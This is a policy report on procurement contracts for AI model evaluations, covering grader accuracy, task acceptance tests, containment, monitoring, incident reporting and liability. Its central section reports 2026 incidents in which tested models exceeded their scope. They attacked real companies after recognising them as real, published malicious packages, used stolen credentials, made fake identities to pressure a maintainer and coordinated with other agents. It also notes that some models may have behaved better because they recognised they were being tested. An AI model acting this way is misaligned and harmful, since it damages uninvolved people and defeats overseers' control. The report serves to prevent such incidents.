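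NIST is taking comments on SP 2400-801, its draft guidance on uplift studies, until 22 February 2027. A contract signed before NIST publishes the final version can cite only the draft, and should state whether the contractor must follow later changes.

### Graders and failed attempts

A language model that marks written answers or long records of an agent's actions will make some mistakes. In another part of the joint exercise, two models judged whether AI agents had handled fraud and sensitive information safely. The models disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language of the test, and were usually more lenient. Judging safety is harder than checking whether an answer is correct, and the human markers did not always agree with each other.

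The contract should set separate limits on how often the grader passes failed attempts and how often it fails successful ones, because overall accuracy can hide a serious problem. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts, and the grader passes both but also passes 5% of the failures. The grader is right about 95% of the time, yet the measured success rate is about 7% instead of 2%. If the grader instead misses a fifth of real successes, excluding a 5% success rate takes 74 attempts rather than 59.

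The experts who check the grader should choose their sample at random and mark it without seeing the grader's marks. To exclude an error rate of 5% or more, they have to check 59 answers and find no errors, by the same arithmetic as for attempts.

Attempts can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Seah and colleagues searched the records for phrases such as "service unavailable" and found signs of an environment fault in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of these tasks could still be solved another way, so the fault wasn't always the reason for the failure.

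How the contractor counts attempts affected by faults can change the score considerably. If a model succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts and faults affect 32 of the failures, its success rate is 20% with those 32 attempts and 29% without them. The contract should define a fault before testing begins and require the contractor to repeat the affected attempts and report both figures. The contractor should pay for the repeats if its own environment caused the fault, and the buyer should pay if the developer's connection failed. Refusals and exhausted token budgets belong in separate categories, since the model may still have the ability in either case.

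### Running the tests again on later models

A government will usually want to know whether the next model is better. To find out, it needs the tasks, harness, environment and grader, with instructions, in a form that its own staff or another contractor can run. The contract can also include an option to have the original contractor repeat the test for a fixed price plus computing costs.

Software changes between tests can be mistaken for progress in AI. If the contractor has improved the harness, it should rerun part of the test on the old model to see how much of the gain comes from the new harness. The report should also give results for individual tasks as well as the average, because UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

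### Paying for tests or for experts' time

A benchmark works well as a fixed deliverable. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one example, DualChem, which should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. A buyer that orders a benchmark at a fixed price knows the cost in advance and can refuse to pay for work that fails its checks.

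Tests can become too easy before the contract ends. UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that the best models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, even with a small token budget. Suppose the hardest task in a new set takes an expert eight hours, and the best models can complete two-hour tasks when the parties sign the contract. At that rate, the best models will be able to complete the hardest task in just over nine months, and the contractor will spend part of that time building the tasks.

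Paying for experts' time lets the buyer change direction. If a new model solves the existing tasks, the experts can write harder ones the following week without a new contract. But the buyer pays even if the experts produce little, and it needs its own technical staff to set priorities and notice slow work. In its notice, NIST asked suppliers for the categories of staff they might use and the prices of similar past work, but it did not say how it would pay.

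A combination would suit most buyers. They could pay a fixed price for the harness and a first set of tasks, then buy a limited number of expert days each month to read the records and repair or replace tasks. They should be able to stop ordering days if the work is poor.

Some tests may cost the government nothing to write. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that in July 2026 NIST began a programme in which researchers and other experts contribute sets of test questions. NIST withholds the questions from developers, runs leading models on them and gives the contributors the results. But contributors choose their own subjects, so a buyer with an urgent or unusual question will still have to pay someone to write the test.

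### Acceptance tests that catch weak work

A contractor paid per task earns more by writing simple ones. If the fee is £2,000 per task and an expert costs £500 a day, an original task that takes five days to write and check loses the contractor £500. A copy of an existing task with a few details changed might take half a day and make a £1,750 profit. The copies would pass a basic check, because a solver that works on the original will probably work on them too.

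A contract that pays extra for tasks that current models fail also rewards broken tasks, because every model fails those. The buyer therefore needs acceptance tests that detect both copied tasks and broken ones.

| Acceptance test | What it catches |
|---|---|
| The solver completes the task several times, each time in a fresh copy of the final environment | Broken or unreliable tasks |
| The grader rejects an empty answer and several plausible wrong ones | Graders that pass almost anything |
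| The grader accepts correct answers in different wording or formats | Graders that miss real successes |
| An expert who didn't write the task solves it from the instructions alone | Missing or misleading information |
| Someone lists the weakness and the main steps of each task and compares them | Copies with minor changes |
| A weak and a strong model both attempt the tasks | Sets that are far too easy, and tasks that need another look because both models fail |
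| Someone reads the records of successful attempts | Shortcuts that avoid the skill being tested |

The buyer shouldn't rely on the test writers' ratings of difficulty. When NIST analysed GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, the ratings only weakly matched how difficult the questions were for AI models. Difficulty estimates based on models' results can help identify faulty questions, such as one that strong models get wrong and weak models get right. This only works once several models have attempted the test, so it is more useful for later checks than for the first delivery.

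Checking every task in full would be expensive, so the solver and grader tests can run automatically on all of them, and experts can examine a random sample that the buyer draws. If 20 tasks in a batch of 100 are faulty, a sample of ten has about a 90% chance of including at least one. If the experts find a fault, the contractor should have to recheck the whole batch at its own expense before the buyer draws a new sample.

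These checks also need a deadline, perhaps 20 working days, because a small contractor can't wait indefinitely to be paid. The buyer could hold back around a tenth of the fee until the first full test run, since some faults appear only when a capable model uses millions of tokens trying different approaches.

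## What went wrong in the evaluation environments of 2026?

During tests in 2026, AI models attacked real companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests. Two cases are documented well enough to show how the instructions and plans for the tests failed. In the first, a contractor's test machines had internet access that neither the contractor nor its customer knew about. In the second, UK AISI gave the models internet access on purpose but didn't tell them what was off limits.

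### Anthropic and its contractor Irregular

Anthropic hires outside companies to build and help run some of its cyber evaluations. One is Irregular, a security company that works for several leading AI developers. Anthropic was both the developer and the customer for this work, but governments buy the same kind of work and also depend on contractors to build environments they may not fully understand. UK AISI has done research with Irregular on the token budgets that cyber tests need.

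The tests were capture-the-flag exercises against fictional targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explains that its prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block misuse, although the models still had their safety training.

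Neither company says in its account of the incidents who was supposed to isolate the machines, or whether any document assigned that job. The only written statement about internet access that they describe was in the prompt, and it was wrong. Even a correct prompt would not have obliged anyone to disconnect the machines, because a prompt only instructs the model.

Anthropic started looking for problems on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in six runs:

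- **Claude Opus 4.7, four runs.** The model had trouble reaching the fictional company's systems. A real company's domain had the same name, so the model attacked that company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5, one run.** The model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used stolen credentials to get further into the systems of one victim, a security company.
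- **An internal research model, one run.** This model couldn't reach its intended target either. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In two of these incidents, the model searched elsewhere after failing to reach the simulated target. If the target was always unreachable, running a solver in the final environment would have revealed the fault before any model was tested.

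Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September. The AI agents Anthropic used for the first search had missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. The incident happened in January 2026, three months before the earliest one in the July account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task, so the environment apparently lacked a working way to give up.

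Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely. Anthropic found no other cases as serious as these four, which involved seven runs in total.

Spot checks would probably not have found the problem. It occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Reading even one transcript takes a long time, because the runs in these incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

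### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, focuses on the fictional company with the real name. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized firm. Irregular normally checks that its invented names don't belong to real companies or websites, but this time the check missed a little-known domain. The model's instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network but, going by Anthropic's account, did not forbid the model to look anywhere else.

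Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It did not blame the incidents on this schedule, but the schedule leaves little time to check every connection and name. A government that tests models just before release would put its contractors under similar time pressure.

The two companies' accounts don't fully agree. Irregular traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and said that all the public disclosures concerned the same underlying issue. But Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. All three involved the open connection, but the shared name explains only one of them.

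The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out that Irregular had not said how many incidents there were. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised the lack of dates in Irregular's account. He also noted that Irregular had suggested several causes for the name clash. Irregular mentioned human error, the obscurity of the domain and the chance that someone registers a matching domain after the test is designed. Its plan to recheck names before each run directly addresses only the last of these.

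Irregular also plans to agree on each test's setup and assumptions with its customers and document them. That would at least have required someone to write down whether the machines were supposed to have internet access.

### UK AISI's test in July 2026

UK AISI ran the second test itself, comparing a new cyber range with an existing one using seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a real attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But this protected only the institute, because the agents could still reach outside systems over the internet.

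Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

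Some task prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way with correct instructions.

The prompts also didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people. UK AISI had been unsure whether models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as their developers intend, needed such instructions.

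The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and was slow to reconsider it, although it already restricted network access in all its other kinds of evaluation. It also had a warning on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, when AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The team found them through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the test as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but by then the activity had been going on for up to three days. An agent whose traffic looked ordinary might have continued for longer.

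The incident may also have made the measurements less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind, so those runs were not independent. Ten successes are much weaker evidence about the model if the first agent's accounts and files helped the other nine.

### UK AISI's follow-up in October

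The institute later investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its summary of earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

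After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The instruction might have worked better in the original prompt, where operators usually put such rules.

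Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cyber challenges to see how often they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less.

The low scores are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of behaviour rather than skill) in only 2% of samples. The newer Anthropic models raised it far more often, so they may have attacked less because they are better behaved or because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain. It correctly stated in 89% of samples that its tool responses were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

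### METR's reviews

Anthropic and UK AISI asked METR for independent reviews. By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement that gave METR access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. In October UK AISI was sharing its transcripts too. METR does not appear to have published either review by early December 2026, so nearly all the detailed evidence still comes from organisations that were involved in the incidents.

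METR has published two related reviews on other subjects. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) is about the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a company document and did not investigate the incidents. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review, although METR reported that Anthropic made no redactions. METR expected different terms for future work.

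METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations, and as of 31 August had no evidence that any agent had hacked an outsider.

### The two cases compared

| | Anthropic and Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| What each party believed | Neither company knew that the machines had internet access | Staff knew about the access but did not expect agents to use it against real people |
| What the prompts said | The model was in a simulation with no internet access; no limits on where to search | Nothing against using the internet to target outsiders or deceive people; errors in some runs made the task look impossible |
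| What people checked beforehand | Irregular's usual name check missed a real domain; nobody properly tested the internet connections | The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but did not reassess it in time; its checks missed errors in the prompts |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, when it searched old transcripts; the two victims it first reached had not noticed | The institute's security team, through general monitoring |
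| Time from first known action to discovery | About three months for the first three incidents, and about seven for the fourth | Up to three days |
| Who was told, and when | Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, though Anthropic could not reach one at first; the public on 30 July, and on 9 September for the fourth incident | GitHub, the platform that hosted the open-source project, before the public report of 4 August; affected users and other parties were also contacted |

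Anthropic and Irregular needed to agree in writing that the machines would be offline, and then to test whether they were. UK AISI needed a written limit on what the agents could do with their internet access. A clause that said only "the contractor shall configure internet access as agreed" would not have prevented the UK AISI incident, because the agents had exactly the access the institute intended to give them.

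### Other companies' incidents

OpenAI had two cases. In the Hugging Face incident, its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, and no contractor's environment appears to have been involved. The other case happened in Irregular's environment. OpenAI blamed it on an accidental internet connection and a fictional target whose name matched a real domain, in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

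Meta's case also happened in an evaluation with Irregular. According to the AI Incident Database, a configuration error gave the model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Järviniemi and colleagues list a Google incident as a similar case, but it is unclear whether it involved a contractor's environment.

Irregular's environment played a part in incidents at three competing developers. A government that hires the same contractor as the developer could inherit the same fault, and its result would not be a fully independent check on the developer's.

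### Operational failure or misaligned models?

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the people running the tests. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American. Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Good evidence suggests that the incidents happened because the test machines were connected to the internet, the prompts were wrong and nobody was watching the tests closely enough. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline. The lack of limits on the task also contributed. Opus 4.7 treated the real company as part of the exercise because the company was reachable from the test network and the names matched. When researchers replayed parts of the test with added clues that nobody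 had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

By September, though, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also misaligned, mainly because of what it learned about Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then decided on weak grounds that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise it as real.

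Anthropic called this biased reasoning and described the models' willingness to risk harm for the sake of the task as recklessness. It also admitted that in July it had relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed.

The UK AISI incident supports the revised view. The institute had chosen to provide internet access, so a false belief that the machines were offline can't explain what Mythos 5 did there. Models also behaved very differently from one another in the institute's later simulations, which suggests that the environment was not the only cause, although some may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

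The evidence for misalignment has limits. Most of the experiments took place in simulations, so a model that said its target was simulated was correct. The experiments also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decision. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in how it trained the models, and it found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own beyond the exercises.

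Both explanations are probably right. The operational failures explain how the tests could harm outsiders, and misalignment helps explain why some models went ahead despite strong signs that their targets were real. A buyer can do more about the operational failures. It can require a contractor to isolate the network and prove it, but not to supply a well-behaved model, because the model comes from the developer and nobody fully knows before the test how it will behave. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

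## What must the contract say about containment, monitoring and responsibility?

Since the incidents, the British, American and Australian governments have published advice on containing models during tests. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most testing about two months later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that during the pause the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments.

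In October, NIST, the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. In November, the NSA's Australian counterpart, the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which covers cyber tests in which a model can run code or use networks, or in which the developer has reduced the model's safeguards.

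All of this advice is voluntary. The NSA (2026) "strongly encourage[s]" organisations to adopt the American practices, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to impose requirements on developers. A contractor has to follow the advice only if the buyer puts it in the contract, and the published part of the Hack The Box contract doesn't show whether DSIT required anything similar. The terms suggested here therefore adapt the guidance rather than describe existing contracts, though some, such as the check on invented names, come from the incidents instead.

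Guidance usually needs tightening before it can go into a contract. The American agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network destinations "where possible", so a contractor short of time could decide that a list isn't possible and leave it out. The parties also need to define terms such as "harness". The Australian directorate's "AI testing harness" includes the controls, monitoring and supporting infrastructure, but many engineers use the word only for the software that runs the model, so a buyer that orders "a harness" might wrongly assume that it includes monitoring.

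### Ten terms and how to check them

| Term | Requirement | Evidence | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Block every connection except those on a list that gives a reason for each | The list with the buyer's approval, and the firewall settings | Contractor |
| Connection checks | Try every route out before the first run and after every change | Dated results, and records from an outside server that the buyer controls | Contractor |
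| Rules of engagement | Tell the model what it may attack, what it must leave alone and how to give up, and make sure this matches the real configuration | The exact prompt and settings for each run, and a reviewer's comparison of the two | Contractor |
| Invented names | Compare them with real companies, people and domains before each run | Search results, or proof that the contractor owns the domain | Task writer |
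| Permissions | Give the agent only the access that the task needs, with credentials that expire quickly | A list of accounts and expiry times, and a failed login with an expired credential | Contractor |
| Live monitoring | Watch every run while it is in progress | A staff rota, and the time taken to notice staged violations | Contractor |
| Authority to stop | Name people at the buyer and the contractor who can each stop a run alone | A timed shutdown drill | Contractor |
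| Logs | Keep complete records where the agent can't change them | A count that matches runs started with runs recorded | Contractor |
| Notice | Tell the buyer, the developer, affected parties and the right government body by fixed deadlines | A contact list, and dated messages from a drill | Contractor |
| Restart | Find the cause, fix it and repeat the connection checks | A signed report from someone outside the test team | Buyer |

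The last column assumes the contractor runs the test on its own machines. If the buyer supplies the machines, it should take over most of the contractor's duties. Either way, the contract needs to assign each duty to one organisation, because two organisations that share a duty may each assume the other has done it.

### Closing the network

Even in an "offline" test, the list of permitted connections usually has to include one to the developer's computers, because the harness must reach the model there. The computer from which the agent launches its attacks doesn't need that connection, so the contractor can run the harness on a separate machine and give only that machine a route out. The American agencies recommend sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, which can record it and cut it off.

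The list should also specify what the agent may do at each destination. Agents often need to download software packages, so a contractor might allow access to a public package registry. Mythos 5 published its malicious package to such a registry. A gateway that allowed downloads and blocked uploads would have prevented that. Copying the necessary packages into the range beforehand would be even safer.

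For the connection checks, the contractor can try to reach an outside server that the buyer controls. It should try from every machine in the range and by every available route, including web requests, email and domain name lookups. People sometimes forget domain name lookups, but an agent can hide data in the names it looks up. The buyer then searches its server's records for anything that arrived. These records are better evidence than an error message inside the range, because a request can get out even if the reply never gets back.

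The contract should also define "change". Someone who adds a tool or alters a cloud setting may not think they have changed the network. A short automated check at the start of each run would catch most of these cases without an argument about the definition.

The American agencies also recommend having people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. They would use AI for this only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, because a model that breaks out during the check could do real damage.

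The contractor can easily make invented names safe by using a domain ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. If the scenario needs an ordinary-looking address, the contractor can buy the domain for a few pounds a year, so that a stray connection reaches only the contractor. The contractor still has to search company registers, because a real firm may have the same name but a different domain.

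### Instructions and permissions

The American agencies recommend giving agents clear instructions about the scope of the task and any rules of engagement. Anthropic's prompts failed to do this because they described a network that didn't exist. A contractor can prevent this mismatch by generating the prompt's description of the network from the same file that configures the firewall, so that any change to the file updates both.

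The rules should require a working command that lets the agent give up on its task. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task, so an agent that cannot quit may be more dangerous than one that can report failure.

The Australian directorate cautions against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. In UK AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 occasionally attacked even when explicitly told not to. An instruction in the prompt should therefore not count as meeting the contract's network requirement.

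Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent can use a password or access token that it finds. But the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 hours or more of active work, so if a token expires after an hour, the harness has to renew it during the run, from a place the agent can't reach. Cloud machines need particular care, because software running on one can often request credentials for the rest of the account.

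The American agencies also recommend using each machine for only one run and limiting communication between agents. Wiping a machine removes any notes one agent leaves on it for the next, but it would not have removed the public messages an agent left during UK AISI's test. Only tighter network controls could have prevented those messages.

### Watching a run and stopping it

Live monitoring should start with automatic rules, because some violations need no interpretation. If a machine contacts an address that isn't on the permitted list, the gateway can cut it off at once. Other violations, such as an agent misusing a permitted website, are harder to recognise. For these, an AI monitor can read the agent's actions and alert a person when something looks wrong.

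METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because people can't read so much data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Experts whom Johnson's outlet interviewed favoured combining human oversight, technical controls and AI. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) supports their caution, describing many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

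One person can oversee only a limited number of simultaneous runs. Suppose an AI monitor raises one false alarm for every 20 hours that an agent works. With 40 agents running, a person has two false alarms an hour to check. With 500 agents there are 25 an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, and the person will probably start to dismiss them unread. The contract can limit the number of runs per person on duty, or require the system to pause a run until someone has checked its alarm.

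The contract needs one time limit for noticing a violation and another for stopping the run. UK AISI took much longer to notice its incident than to stop it. Even an hour can be too long, as the spread of Mythos 5's malicious package showed. A buyer could require the contractor to stop a run within five minutes of an alert and measure this in drills, which the American agencies recommend.

During a shutdown, the contractor should first disconnect the machine, then save a copy of its disk and memory, and only then switch it off. Deleting the machine immediately would destroy the evidence. Staff must also look for anything the agent left elsewhere, such as accounts or uploaded files, because these remain after the agent stops.

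A contractor paid per completed run loses money by stopping one, so the contract should require payment for any run the contractor stops in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

### What a check of the logs would find

Spot checks are likely to miss rare incidents unless the sample is very large. A random 1% sample of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six affected runs.

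| Share of runs reviewed | Runs to read | Chance of including at least one of the six |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% |
| 39% | about 55,000 | 95% |
| 50% | 70,503 | 98% |

The records are so long that ten minutes per run is optimistic, and even at that pace one person would need more than five years to read 55,000 runs. Finding no incident in a 1% sample is almost no evidence that none happened. Johnson reported that many researchers at frontier AI companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer.

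The contract should instead require an automated search of every run. The simplest search lists every connection in the network records to an unapproved address. This doesn't require judging the model's motives, and it would catch most incidents like Anthropic's.

An AI filter can then read all the transcripts. Suppose it flags 90% of the affected runs and 1% of the others. People would have to read about 1,415 runs, almost the same number as in the 1% random sample, but these would include, on average, five of the six affected runs. The filter could do much worse if the affected runs shared a feature it missed. To test it, the buyer can plant transcripts of staged violations among the real ones. If the filter catches all of 59 varied examples, the buyer can exclude a miss rate of 5% or more for violations of that kind, by the same arithmetic as for test attempts.

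A search for incidents will miss any in the records it leaves out, as happened in Anthropic's first review. The contractor should count the runs it started and match them against the logs. The developer's count of requests to the model would provide an independent check.

A year seems a reasonable minimum for how long the contractor must keep its logs. Anthropic found its fourth incident about seven months after it happened, so a contractor that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had nothing to search. However, the logs may contain stolen personal data that the contractor has to isolate or delete sooner.

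### Reporting an incident and starting again

The parties first have to agree on what counts as an incident. The American agencies' guidance defines an "SI control incident" ("SI" means AI) as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The action could be an unauthorised payment or message, and need not affect an outsider or involve a computer break-in. The NSA's press release uses a narrower description, actions with real-world impacts, so a buyer should copy the definition from the guidance.

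That definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, which excludes those directed by the operator or by an attacker, for example through a malicious web page that tricks the agent. After a name clash like the one in Irregular's scenario, a contractor could argue that it didn't have to report the attack because the prompt had instructed it. The contract should therefore also require notice whenever an agent reaches a system outside the approved list, whatever the cause.

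The American agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. A single blocked download usually just shows that the firewall is working, and the contractor can include it in a weekly summary. If there are repeated attempts to get round the block, the contractor should report them the same day.

The contractor should tell the buyer about an incident within an hour or so, even if it doesn't yet know the cause, and tell the developer soon afterwards. The same model may be running in other tests, and the EU AI Act may require the developer of a model with systemic risk to report a serious incident to the AI Office.

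Affected parties need enough information to act, so a useful notice would give the times, the addresses involved, what the agent did and the name of someone who can answer questions. Delay also has legal consequences for the victim, because British and European data protection law normally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it. In a readiness checklist, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies whether they have planned for a vendor's test that breaches their systems, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers.

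Outsiders may notice an incident first, as the open-source maintainer did in UK AISI's test. The American agencies recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The buyer can test this channel by sending a message at the weekend and timing the reply.

"Notify government" is ambiguous when the buyer is itself a government body. A testing institute does not handle cyber-attacks, so the contract should also name the authority that does. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated government body, from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge. By that definition, a contractor does not report an incident by mentioning it at an industry meeting.

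American buyers can't yet rely on the planned general rule on incident reporting. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, will require critical infrastructure organisations to report major cyber incidents to CISA, but the rule implementing it was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The rule might not cover an evaluation company anyway.

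After an incident, the contractor should not decide alone when to restart, because it loses money while it waits. Johnson reported that, under the American guidance, executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart work, once they know the risks. The buyer can require a senior person on each side to sign the restart report.

If UK AISI's two-month pause had stopped work by a contractor with five staff at £500 a day each, the 40 lost working days would have cost £100,000. The contractor should bear the cost of a pause if it broke the agreed rules; otherwise, the buyer should pay.

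### Who pays for the damage?

The contract can divide the cost of an incident between the buyer and the contractor, but it can't stop a victim from suing either of them. A limit on the contractor's liability to the buyer does not limit what the contractor owes an outsider. The contractor may therefore ask the buyer for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the contractor's losses if an outsider makes a claim.

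Buyers often base liability limits on the contract price, but that price is a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do. A £100,000 test of a model that can break into hospital computer systems could cause more damage than a £5 million set of chemistry questions.

Each party should be responsible for what it controls. If the contractor leaves open a connection it had agreed to close, it should pay for the resulting harm. If the buyer insists on open internet access, as UK AISI did in its own test, the buyer should pay for any harm that results, provided the contractor followed the agreed rules. The developer controls the model's behaviour but isn't a party to this contract, so the buyer would have to settle the developer's share of responsibility in the access agreement.

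The buyer may have limited power to promise an indemnity. American agencies generally can't accept open-ended liabilities that Congress hasn't funded, and British departments may need Treasury approval for unusual ones. An indemnity with a fixed ceiling is easier to approve. For example, the contractor could cover the first £2 million of losses through insurance and the buyer the next £10 million.

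Professional indemnity insurance usually covers mistakes in the contractor's work, and cyber insurance covers some losses from breaches, but either policy may exclude AI, deliberate attacks or work on offensive tools. If a contractor tells an agent to break into one network and the agent breaks into another, the insurer could argue that the contractor carried out a deliberate attack. A certificate showing £5 million of cover doesn't rule this out, so the buyer should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers an agent that leaves the test environment.

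Computer misuse law adds a criminal risk. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 bans knowingly accessing a computer without authorisation, and some of its offences also cover recklessness about damage. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans intentional unauthorised access and lets some victims sue. Both laws depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when a person starts an AI agent that chooses its own target.

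A contractor that honestly believed its range was offline would probably have a good defence. That belief is harder to defend after the incidents of 2026, especially if the contractor never checked. A government contract doesn't authorise access to other people's computers, since normally only those who control a computer can do that. The contract should list the systems the agent may attack and include written permission from whoever controls each one.

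### Subcontractors and cloud providers

A contractor may hire one company to build the range and another to host it. Every company in the chain needs the same rules on network access, logs and incident reporting. If the host has 24 hours to tell the range builder, and the range builder and contractor each have another 24 hours to pass the report on, the buyer may not hear about an incident for three days. Subcontractors should tell the buyer directly, at the same time as they tell the company that hired them.

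The main contractor should remain responsible for its subcontractors' failures and need the buyer's consent to replace them. Replacing a host also changes the network, so the contract should require the connections to be checked again.

Large cloud providers generally let customers attack their own rented machines within limits, but forbid attacks on anyone else's. Some kinds of test need the provider's permission. A small contractor can rarely negotiate these terms, so it has to check them before making promises to the buyer. The provider also normally makes the customer responsible for configuring its own firewall and for any connection it leaves open.

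A provider that detects an attack may suspend the contractor's account during a test. That could protect outsiders, but it could also lock the contractor out of its logs just when it needs them. The contractor should tell the provider's security team about the test beforehand and keep a second copy of the logs with another provider or the buyer.

### Sample clauses

These clauses are illustrations in plain words. They don't come from a published contract, and the numbers are only starting points for negotiation.

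1. **Network.** The Contractor must block every connection from the evaluation environment except those in Schedule A. The Buyer must approve each exception and the reason for it. Before the first run and after any change, the Contractor must test that all other connections fail and give the Buyer the results.
2. **Stopping a run.** A trained person must be on duty whenever a model is running. That person or the Buyer may stop any run immediately. The Contractor must disconnect the environment within five minutes and preserve all records. The Buyer will pay for any run that the Contractor stops in good faith.
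3. **Notice and restart.** If an agent reaches any system outside Schedule A, the Contractor must stop all similar runs and tell the Buyer within one hour. It must tell the Developer, the owner of the system and the authority named in Schedule B within 24 hours. Testing may restart only when the Buyer has accepted a written report on the cause and new test results.
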